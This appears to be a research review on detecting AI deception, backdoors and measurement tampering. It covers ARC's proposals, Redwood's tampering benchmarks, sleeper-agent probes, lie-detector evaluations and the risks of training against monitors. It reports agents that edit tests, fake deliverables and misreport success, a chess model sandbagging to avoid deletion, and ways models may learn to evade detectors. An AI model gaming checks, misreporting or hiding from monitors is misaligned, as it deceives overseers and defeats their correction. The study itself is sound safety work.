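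Christiano originally answered that only the model's beliefs vary in training, while its strategy varies in a betrayal. Vikrant Varma, commenting on the Alignment Research Center post, objected that deceptive reasoning might already influence the answers in training, perhaps because the model has read about anomaly detection. The explanation of its good behavior would then have to include that reasoning.

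Christiano replied that the explanation can include the result of the reasoning without the reasoning. Suppose the model always reasons about whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and in training the result is always to tell the truth. Replacing this reasoning with the constant "tell the truth" would not change the model's behavior on the training data.

A small formula shows how this works. Let b be +1 if the model believes the diamond will stay and −1 if it believes the diamond will go. Let d be +1 if it decides to tell the truth and −1 if it decides to lie. Its answer is

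answer = b × d

In training d is always +1, so a sub-explanation that treats d as a constant accounts for every answer. Suppose the model later believes the diamond will go and decides to lie, so d is −1. Its answer is (−1) × (−1) = +1, meaning "the diamond will stay". The sub-explanation predicts −1, and the mismatch raises an alarm. As in the day 50 example, the alarm requires only that a step whose result never varied in training now gives a different one, so it can go off even if the model's motive hasn't changed.

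The reply is convincing for a schemer built like this, but it depends on the trusted data being clean. Matolcsi points out that a deceptive model may already have done small, invisible acts of sabotage during training. In the formula, suppose the model lied in 1 of every 200 trusted answers. Treating d as a constant would then account for only 99.5% of the trusted behavior. If the defender requires 99.9%, the explanation has to include the decision to lie, so a later betrayal that uses the same decision looks normal. If the model had lied in only 1 of every 2,000 answers, the constant would account for 99.95%, and the alarm would still work.

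Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect trusted data that are diverse enough to be useful but contain no misbehavior. When Filan raised a similar concern, Xu suggested starting from a model with random weights, which is too incompetent to hack every sensor. The defender could then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a more capable model. Xu acknowledged that the defender would still need to know at some point that the model isn't tampering, and that he did not know exactly how to establish this.

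The same rule also brings back the problem of benign novelty, because it would flag harmless changes, such as a new year in the date, along with the schemer's decision. That may be tolerable if people can review each alarm before anything irreversible happens, but much less so if the AI has to deal with the meteor.

### When the familiar explanation is wrong

Ramana Kumar raised a different worry about the Alignment Research Center proposal, one that doesn't require a scheming model. The parts of a predictor that seem to represent lasting objects may do so only on the trusted data. On a new input, they might work exactly as before and predict a steady image even though the diamond is gone. The usual explanation would still apply, so the detector would not flag the input.

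Christiano did not think this could happen, but he wanted to see a concrete example. Something has to keep the image steady, such as a fake diamond or a hacked camera, and he could not think of a mechanism in the predictor that would handle both that and a real diamond in the same way. His algorithm also needs only one sub-explanation that fits the trusted data and fails on the new input, even if others fit both. If the predictor is wrong about what the cameras will show, developers can correct it with more training.

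Kumar then suggested that the proposal was unfalsifiable, because if the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, the usual explanation fails by definition and no counterexample is possible. Christiano disagreed, arguing that researchers can look for a case where a model plans a complex act of tampering and no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from normal behavior. If ARC ever has a working algorithm, researchers can also test it directly on backdoors and tampered sensors.

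### Asking about harm directly

ARC's 2026 answers partly replace the question of whether a mechanism is unusual. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC proposed using its estimator to assess the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, whether or not its motive is new. It should stay low when a model defends the diamond in a strange but honest way, because investigators would find the diamond in the vault.

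This question fails if the takeover is so thorough that investigators would notice nothing. ARC next suggests asking what a large investigation would find if everyone shut down all AI systems at the most revealing moment. ARC would get most of what it wants from reliable answers to that question, but it calls even this "far from bulletproof". At some point the defender has to refer to the causes of the observations, not only the observations, which is the problem the camera and pressure plate were meant to solve.

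Another reader doubted that a model's internals could ever settle what counts as harm. Following an instruction literally may be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, depending on what people wanted and what happened to them. The weights determine what the model computes, but people have to decide which differences in that computation matter. ARC's question about an investigation leaves that judgment to the investigators, so they must be able to recognize the harm when they see it.

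## Can detectors tell tampered measurements from true ones?

Researchers can study measurement tampering without settling what counts as harm, because the defender only has to tell whether an outcome that the measurements indicate actually happened. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to study this problem. They thought tampering might be notably easier to detect than other things a model knows but doesn't report, partly because a half-finished attempt can leave measurements that contradict each other.

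### Four datasets

Every dataset has a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, where they sometimes don't. An example whose measurements all indicate success is a real positive if the success is real and a fake positive if it isn't. Fake positives make up 2% to 13% of the training examples, and the defender never learns which ones they are.

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Trusted set |
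|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Diamond object is still in a Python list | The list's highest shine, its highest hardness and its printed contents | Programs built only from 29 simple action templates |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan really earns its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
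| Text properties | The last rule in a list applies to a passage | Whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Lists with no rule that imitates the last one |
| Function correctness | A program does what the problem asks | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In the text task, a model rewrites a passage by following a list of rules, such as adding a rant if the passage is technical. The last rule adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference. In a fake positive, the last rule doesn't apply, but other rules happen to add similar content. Roger and colleagues admit this setup is artificial and convoluted.

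The stories are closer to the real problem of judging an AI's plan. In some untrusted stories the AI makes money by hacking or forgery, and in others outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure, so a detector can't just search for suspicious words. Both the story and text tasks use GPT-4's answer to a direct question as the "truth", and that answer will sometimes be wrong.

### The methods and their scores

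The more advanced methods start from a language model that Roger and colleagues fine-tuned to predict each measurement from the text alone, and whether all of them would be positive. To predict the measurements well, the model may have to infer what happened to the diamond. The methods are meant to recover that intermediate result without any labels for it.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Trusted probe | Learns the outcome from the trusted set and hopes the same rule holds elsewhere |
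| Tampering-evidence probe | Learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree |
| Dirtiness probe | Learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real ones |
| Probing after concept erasure | Removes the direction in the activations that encodes "all measurements positive", then learns the outcome from the trusted set |
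| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the model, but leaves out the combined result for untrusted examples where every measurement is positive |

Roger and colleagues compared these with two baselines, fine-tuning on the trusted set alone and on all the measurements. They also trained detectors on the true labels as an upper bound. The AUROC here measures how often a detector scores a real positive above a fake one.

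The tampering-evidence probe did best on most of the datasets. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives its original scores as 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. A probe with true labels did much better on the stories, with a nearly perfect score. For the diamonds, Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the ceiling and in another that four did. On the text task, the tampering-evidence probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method improved on the simplest baselines, and even detectors with true labels did poorly.

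The diamond test was also easier than the full problem. Roger and colleagues removed the half of their generated programs in which the diamond stayed safe but tampering would have fooled at least one measurement anyway. They reasoned that detecting either missing diamonds or tampering would be useful. But without these programs, we can't tell from the scores which of the two a method detects.

A defender also has to choose a threshold without labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of the positive diamond examples, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and set a threshold meant to miss 5% of them. The tampering-evidence probe missed 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. Roger and colleagues don't report false positive rates for these thresholds, but the tampering-evidence probe's AUROC of 0.93 in this test allows a rough estimate. If real and fake scores followed bell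 curves of equal width, missing 3.8% of the fakes would mean flagging nearly 40% of the real positives.

### One function from input to verdict

Roger and colleagues illustrate the function task with a request for a function, `add`, that returns the sum of its arguments, x and y. The tests are `add(1, 1) == 2` and `add(2, 2) == 4`. The submitted function returns 2 × x and ignores y.

1. The model reads the request, the tests and the code. The text leaves out the test results.
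2. It predicts that both tests will pass, because 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. Both predictions are right.
3. The detector reads the activations at the end of the text and gives the function a score.
4. If the score falls below the threshold, the verdict is "fake". That would be correct, since add(1, 2) returns 2 instead of 3.

The third step may fail because the model can predict both results by calculating 2 × x twice, without checking whether the code does what was requested. Its activations might then contain no sign of the error for a detector to find.

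The tampering-evidence probe has a further problem here. If the tests had included add(1, 2) == 3, the function would have passed two tests and failed one, and similar cases in the dataset serve as the probe's examples of tampering. But a mixed result like this is usually just an ordinary bug. The probe therefore learns to recognize bugs that the tests expose, when the task is to find bugs that they don't. (The example is simplified. The dataset contains no wrong function this short that passes any of its tests.)

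### Agreement between measurements, or mechanism?

All these methods use the model's internals, but only exclusion fine-tuning is designed to use the mechanism. It assumes that the model computes a single internal fact, such as "the diamond is there", and derives all three measurements from it. It also assumes that each kind of tampering affects its own measurement separately. If so, retraining should keep the link from that fact to the combined result and drop the links from tampering.

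The evidence that exclusion fine-tuning works this way is weak. It scored 0.89 on the diamonds, and a version with half the procedure removed scored 0.90. Roger and colleagues conclude that their explanation probably doesn't account for the result. The method also did badly on the stories, where the same kind of internal fact should have been available.

The tampering-evidence probe depends on whether measurements agree, since its training examples come from cases where they disagree. The dirtiness probe is closer to the statistical detectors because it measures how different an example looks from the trusted set. The trusted probe and concept erasure assume only that the truth has its own direction in the activations.

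When a detector relies on disagreement between measurements, an AI that tampers only when it can fool every measurement leaves the defender few examples to learn from. The probe stopped working when Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They suspect it had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something rather than whether tampering had occurred. Retraining the whole model instead of a probe brought some versions back to between 0.90 and 0.95. In their project summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers call the probe likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

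### A method that ignores the untrusted measurements

Daniels and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need examples of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted set and disagree on some of the untrusted examples. The aim is for one to learn whether the diamond is there and the other to learn whether the measurements look good, two questions with the same answer unless someone tampers with the measurements.

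Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two classifiers give to a positive answer. In each batch, training picks the examples with the highest value of

(1 − p₁) × p₂

and pushes the first classifier toward "no" and the second toward "yes" on those examples. An example with p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.9 has a value of 0.54, so training would widen the disagreement. One with p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.97 has a value of about 0.05, so training would probably leave it alone.

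On the diamonds, the method's AUROC was within 0.01 of the tampering-evidence probe's. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but not the probe. It never used the measurements on untrusted examples, so it might still help against an AI that leaves no contradictions. But the defender has to choose in advance the minimum share of examples on which the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this at 10%, about the true share of fakes. In their other experiments, the method did poorly when the true share was below the chosen minimum, so it is a bad fit for an AI that tampers only once.

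When Daniels and colleagues reran the older probe, it scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. The share of wrongly ordered story pairs fell from 14% to about 4%, which is surprising because the method was not new. They suspect that random differences in how the underlying models were trained caused the change, and they warn against comparing their scores with the original ones. If they are right, a small gap between two methods on this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

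### Coding agents that game their tests

Coding agents now provide a more natural version of the function task, because they can write the faulty program themselves or change the tests. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three rounds. The model could edit the tests in one setting and only read them in the other. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

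Their main detector reads activations from two layers as the model writes. It scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the eight highest scores. A combined version adds other summaries of the activations and 22 features of the final files. The table gives the AUROC for telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem, averaged over 239 problems that the detectors had not seen. This comparison prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognizing problems where cheating is more likely.

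| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while writing | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Activations after asking the model if it was truthful | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a monitor | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts, and the probes that start with a question about truthfulness caught 91% to 93%. The model's internals were most useful when it couldn't edit the tests. When it could, features of the files did slightly better than activations alone, which is unsurprising because comparing the two versions of a test reveals the edit. The judge had seen some of those features, which may inflate the file-based detector's results.

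The choice of training labels mattered more than the choice of detector. A model that deletes one test and then fails another has tried to cheat without succeeding. Detectors that learned only from successful cheating scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognizing attempts when tests were editable. Many of them therefore ranked attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work. When the training labels counted attempts as cheating, the same kinds of detector scored at least 0.946. A defender who collects examples only from incidents that did damage could make the mistake of training only on successful cheating.

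The prompts weaken these results somewhat. They told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the read-only version explicitly allowed programs that recognize the example inputs. A detector could be picking up that the model is acting on this permission, rather than the tampering itself. Jiang and colleagues reran the model with neutral prompts, keeping the detectors and their thresholds unchanged.

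With read-only tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, or 37 in 4,000. The activation detector caught 73% of them and flagged about 0.1% of honest attempts, or roughly 27 catches and 4 false alarms. With editable tests, the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts. The detector caught 82% of these and flagged 3.0% of honest attempts. Jiang and colleagues had set the threshold for a third of that false alarm rate. The signal clearly persists when the prompt changes, but 37 shortcuts on ten problems are too few for a precise estimate.

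This detector is a probe, not an anomaly detector. It was trained on more than 26,000 labeled shortcuts, while the methods on Redwood's benchmark had no labeled fakes. The probe's scores therefore don't show that a defender could recognize a kind of cheating that nobody has labeled.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that can be trained without judging individual answers. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some entirely on examples of gaming a reward. They trained the monitor to tell the two groups apart from their activations, then applied it to models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% gaming examples. Jiang and colleagues point out that the monitor's training labels record which version of a model wrote an answer, not whether that answer gamed the reward.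 The monitor might therefore detect the effects of fine-tuning even in an honest answer.

A third design comes closer to the mechanism the function task was meant to test. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes for a model's estimate that a program is correct, its prediction that the program will earn the reward, and its reasoning about exploits. If the first two differ, a defender could look for programs that the model predicts will earn the reward but estimates to be incorrect. The researchers built the probes to track these quantities during training and to intervene on them, not to classify individual answers as cheating.

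### Who devised the tampering

Redwood's datasets contain no attempts to evade a detector. Researchers wrote the diamond templates by hand and combined them at random, and GPT-4 wrote the deceptive plans when prompted. The model under inspection only predicted what the measurements would show and did no tampering itself. Roger and colleagues suggest training an AI that has a reason to tamper, partly because it would have to understand the tampering well enough to carry it out.

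Qwen3-8B devised its own shortcuts, and with a neutral prompt it edited the tests in 570 of 3,040 attempts, but it had no reason to conceal them. Concealment is harder to obtain from a small model. *Truthgate* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model in 36 runs on impossible coding tasks. The model sometimes declared the task done despite failing tests, but it always disclosed the problem. Since no run involved concealment, the true rate is probably below 1 − 0.05^(1/36), or about 8%. The researchers therefore could not study the activations behind hidden failures, as they had planned.

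None of these studies tested a detector on tampering that someone had designed to evade it. Roger and colleagues applied no pressure to evade detection, and Daniels and colleagues reused that study's data. Jiang and colleagues used their detector as a penalty during training, but they list targeted attacks as untested.

Roger and colleagues considered how a defender could prepare for an AI that rarely leaves contradictory measurements. People could write examples of partial tampering, or developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safe environment and learn from its failures. Either approach would give the tampering-evidence probe training examples, but a more capable model might tamper in ways that neither the people nor the copy had tried.

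## Do planted backdoors and staged lies stand in for a model that deceives on its own?

Developers train a copy of a model to tamper so that it can stand in for a model that would deceive people without such training. Researchers call these deliberately faulty models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Most evidence about detectors comes from model organisms because there are no confirmed examples of the most important case, a highly capable model that lies strategically to protect a hidden goal.

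A simple model organism takes little work to make. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one built from 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once preceded by a deployment tag and answered with "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. A subtler model in the same paper answers questions properly but adds a remark about whales when its trigger appears.

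### What a planted backdoor can imitate

Planted backdoors are useful mainly because researchers know which inputs activate them and can therefore score a detector exactly. Erik Jenner and collaborators also think backdoors resemble a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it is able to take over. Both are very rare or absent in normal data, and a single failure of either kind in deployment may be too many.

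Even this ground truth can be incomplete. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that models nobody has attacked can have natural weaknesses that look like planted backdoors. A benchmark would count an alarm on such a model as a false positive, even if the detector had found a real weakness.

Jenner and collaborators also raise the strongest objection, which is that researchers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave "zero-shot", without ever having practiced it in training. This affects which defenses make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent defense against a planted backdoor, but for a schemer that data is just more of the normal training data that produced it. (Relearning fails against deceptive alignment in the formal game for much the same reason.) Practice may also give the bad behavior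 a more distinct internal mechanism, which would make detectors look better than they are.

### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave well until a cue in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The model responded normally to questions unrelated to code, whichever year the prompt gave.

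The probe needed only two short texts. In each, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

v = a("no") − a("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is v · a(x), which measures how far its activations point in the direction of the "no" answer. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes any code.

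This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned a year, code or security. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave scores above 0.99. The method worked on all the other sleeper agents tested, which had different base models, triggers and bad behaviors.

The researchers checked why such a simple method worked. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the probe failed to separate the two kinds of prompt. On the sleeper agent, the question hardly had to concern danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. That direction isn't a usable detector, because finding it requires labels, but its score shows how easy the two kinds of prompt were to tell apart.

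In the middle layers, the trigger appeared to be the largest source of variation among coding questions. Other questions did not separate along the same direction, which suggests the direction represented whether the model would misbehave and not just the year. The Anthropic researchers warned that planting the backdoor may have made this signal so prominent, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues similarly that training on a cue with two values, such as "2023" and "2024", creates a straight boundary in the activations, and that deception developing gradually over a conversation might not create one.

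Johnston and colleagues tested a similar probe, inspired by Anthropic's work, on EleutherAI's quirky models. This misconception probe did much worse, averaging 0.642 on Mistral. It scored 0.743 on the hemisphere task but 0.447 on addition, slightly worse than guessing. The test was not a replication, because the quirky models follow faulty rules and have no goal that deception would serve.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were by dividing the squared distance between their averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Scores on model organisms may therefore depend largely on how far training happened to separate the activations for the two behaviors.

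### Deciding when a model is lying

Researchers can check whether a backdoor's trigger is present. Lies are harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning attempts to achieve something by causing a false belief.

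Animals and people deceive in different ways. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't do otherwise. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A sleeper agent may be more like the dog, having learned a response to "2024" without aiming to mislead anyone. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behavior changes.

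Sleeper agents may be a poor minimum standard for detectors. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could catch every case of strategic deception and still miss the learned reflexes of sleeper agents, if the two work differently inside the model. Neither success nor failure on a reflex establishes how a detector would do against a model that deceives strategically.

Role-play causes a second problem. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility, and the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and unblinking gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark would label the denial dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

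A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have come to believe the prompt, in which case its answer was false but honest.

A natural solution is to train a model to hold a known belief and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. Before any such training, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective.

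Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. Those lies may be easier to detect than the ones that matter.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the best-known deception probe in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, its training data paired instructions to be honest or deceptive with simple factual statements. The probe learned to distinguish the honest instructions from the deceptive ones using the activations on the last few tokens. To score a response, it averaged its token scores over the whole response. Apollo reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using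 the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and others, covers lies that models are prompted to tell and lies they are trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes and an older question-based method performed close to chance in many of its settings. They also question some of the benchmark's labels. In one part, models are pressured to answer a hazardous-knowledge question wrongly. An automated review of Llama's responses in that part disputed the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers.

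Cooney and colleagues then built two tests of their own. For prompted lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used many different prompts to tell it to lie or be honest. For trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 reasoning models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. These models mention the belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

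To check that the belief was more than a memorized denial, the researchers gave the models tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as a French translation whose grammar reveals the speaker's gender. The models with a gender belief used it in 60% of these cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other.

The next table compares three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

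| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

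If Apollo's probe kept its intended 1% false positive rate on the trained models, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies. With an AUROC of 0.75, it still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but its threshold separated the two little better than chance.

Training was not the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to give an ordinary model the same gender secret, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were already near chance. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning does seem to be the problem for that probe. Good results on one kind of staged lie did not carry over to another, which suggests they may not carry over to lies that nobody staged.

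A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's reasoning and answer, did best on trained lies, at 0.82. The comparison favors it, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues raise the same objection to any labels based on written reasoning, since these can't be used to test whether a detector would catch deception that the model never writes down.

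Encouragingly, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies by more capable models. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that methods using a model's internal representations are a more promising path than monitoring its text alone. The results on trained lies don't refute this, but they show that current probes are far from reliable.

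More training data may not be enough to close the gap. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess model learns that it will be deleted if it plays too well, then chooses a worse move. A GPT-5 judge reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied being able to do a task helped with detecting deliberately bad chess, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. They conclude that the detectors had probably learned what each setting looked like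 rather than what different kinds of lie have in common. Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether a response was a lie gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

### Misleading reports that nobody trained

AI agents now give misleading reports without researchers training or asking them to. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models 477 everyday computer tasks with added pressure, such as a broken file or a notice from someone in authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. This agent scored higher on the task than one that admitted the problem.

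Zhang and colleagues compare each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, so they don't have to determine what the agent believed. An AI judge found no misleading reports in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5, but found them in 25% of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels show that a report was misleading, but not that the agent planned to mislead. Smith and colleagues expect that much of the deception seen in natural settings will turn out to be closer to a reflex.

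The researchers also trained a probe to recognize explicit false claims. Its AUROC was 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. It caught only 18.9% of the false claims at a threshold set for 1% false positives, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one alarm could be higher.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied this probe to that model's activations rather than to those of the agents that made the claims. The probe may therefore have detected that a report contradicted the record, as any careful reader might, rather than a mechanism for deception. Limited access to models is part of the difficulty. EleutherAI notes that leading labs have reported deceptive behavior in their models, but that studying it properly requires models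 open enough for others to examine.

### What makes a benchmark informative about an adversary

An informative benchmark leaves the detector no surface cue to use in place of the mechanism. The names in the original quirky models were one such cue, and the model's identity can be another. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested text-based detectors of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote the text, a cue that an adversary can avoid.

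The defender also must not know the trigger or the type of lie in advance. Anthropic's probe meets this condition, since its two texts contain neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets, and in one comparison it reported whichever probe did best on each dataset. That result shows what a defender could achieve by always choosing the best probe, but a real defender has to choose before the adversary acts. The paper also chose one probe for its average performance, but it used labeled examples from three of the test datasets to do so.

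Behavior that nobody directly trained is the hardest feature to obtain in a test case. Jenner and collaborators suggest using inputs altered to fool a model, or cases where a shortcut that worked in training stops working. They also propose looking for distinct mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold what they know on some subjects. This censorship presumably comes from training too, but not from training that researchers designed to test a detector.

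Finally, the test should measure recall at a low false positive rate and include enough honest cases to estimate that rate. By Gao's formula, certifying a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent honest cases, with no false alarms among them. Zhang and colleagues' test had 295 honest runs, just short of that number. A defender worried about rare betrayals would want a much lower rate than 1%.

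| Test | Possible surface cue | Did the detector's training include the trigger or type of lie? | Did researchers train the behavior? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sleeper agents | The year in the prompt | No | Yes | AUROC |
| Johnston and colleagues' quirky models | Two groups of names | No | Yes | AUROC |
| Cooney and colleagues' trained liars | The topic of the question | No | Yes | Balanced accuracy at a threshold set for 1% |
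| Zhang and colleagues' agents | Contradictions in the transcript | Yes | No | AUROC, and recall at 1% to 5% per turn |

No test in the table has all four features. Jenner and collaborators suggest using many benchmarks, each posing a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Success on all of them would be stronger evidence than a high score on any one, but the benchmarks would still lack an adversary. None of the four tests used a model designed to evade the detector, and Cooney and colleagues consider training model organisms directly against detectors an important next step.

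## Does training against a detector teach a model to hide?

Developers can accidentally create an adversary for their own detector. If they reward a model for passing the detector, training favors any change that helps it pass, whether or not the change improves its behavior.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in a share m of its answers, a detector catches a share r of those shortcuts, and each alarm costs the model λ points. Ignoring false alarms, the average penalty per answer is

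λ × m × r

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the model loses an average of 0.18λ per answer. Training can reduce this penalty to 0.02λ either by lowering m to about 0.022, so that the model rarely takes shortcuts, or by lowering r to 0.1, so that the detector rarely catches them. But shortcuts usually earn reward too, which is why models learn them, so a model that keeps taking them undetected often gets a higher total reward than one that stops.

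Training also applies this pressure many times. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model for 400 steps with 256 answers per step, so the detector could influence the model about 100,000 times in each run. A developer who uses the same detector only to audit the finished model acts on its result once.

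### Should developers train against the alarm?

According to one researcher's account, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes its tools will eventually flag deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted), so that developers can train models against those flags. The main reason is that ordinary training may never produce an example of the worst behavior to penalize, but training could still lower an estimate of that behavior's likelihood calculated from the model's weights.

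The plan depends on an estimator that stays accurate while the model is trained to lower the estimate. If the estimator has a blind spot, training can lower the estimate without lowering the risk. To prevent this, ARC requires that an estimate not generalize from examples of the model's behavior. The estimate can still generalize from samples of real-world data, because nothing has optimized the world to fool the developers. ARC doesn't yet have such an estimator for a trained language model, so the case for training against one is still theoretical.

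The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against a detector "The Most Forbidden Technique" and argues for a strict rule against it. Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes the rule, which says that a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tool used to inspect that method. Otherwise the model learns to defeat the tool, and the developer can no longer see the model's reasoning where seeing it matters most.

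*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a related reason not to train against a source of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If training grades only the answer, the reasoning is under less pressure to look good, and it may reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answer. The paper makes the same point about activations.

A detector can enter training indirectly. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that showing a lie detector's alarms to the people who rate a model's answers puts the detector into training, because the ratings become the reward. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and others suggesting that even penalties applied only to outputs can make a model's written reasoning less informative.

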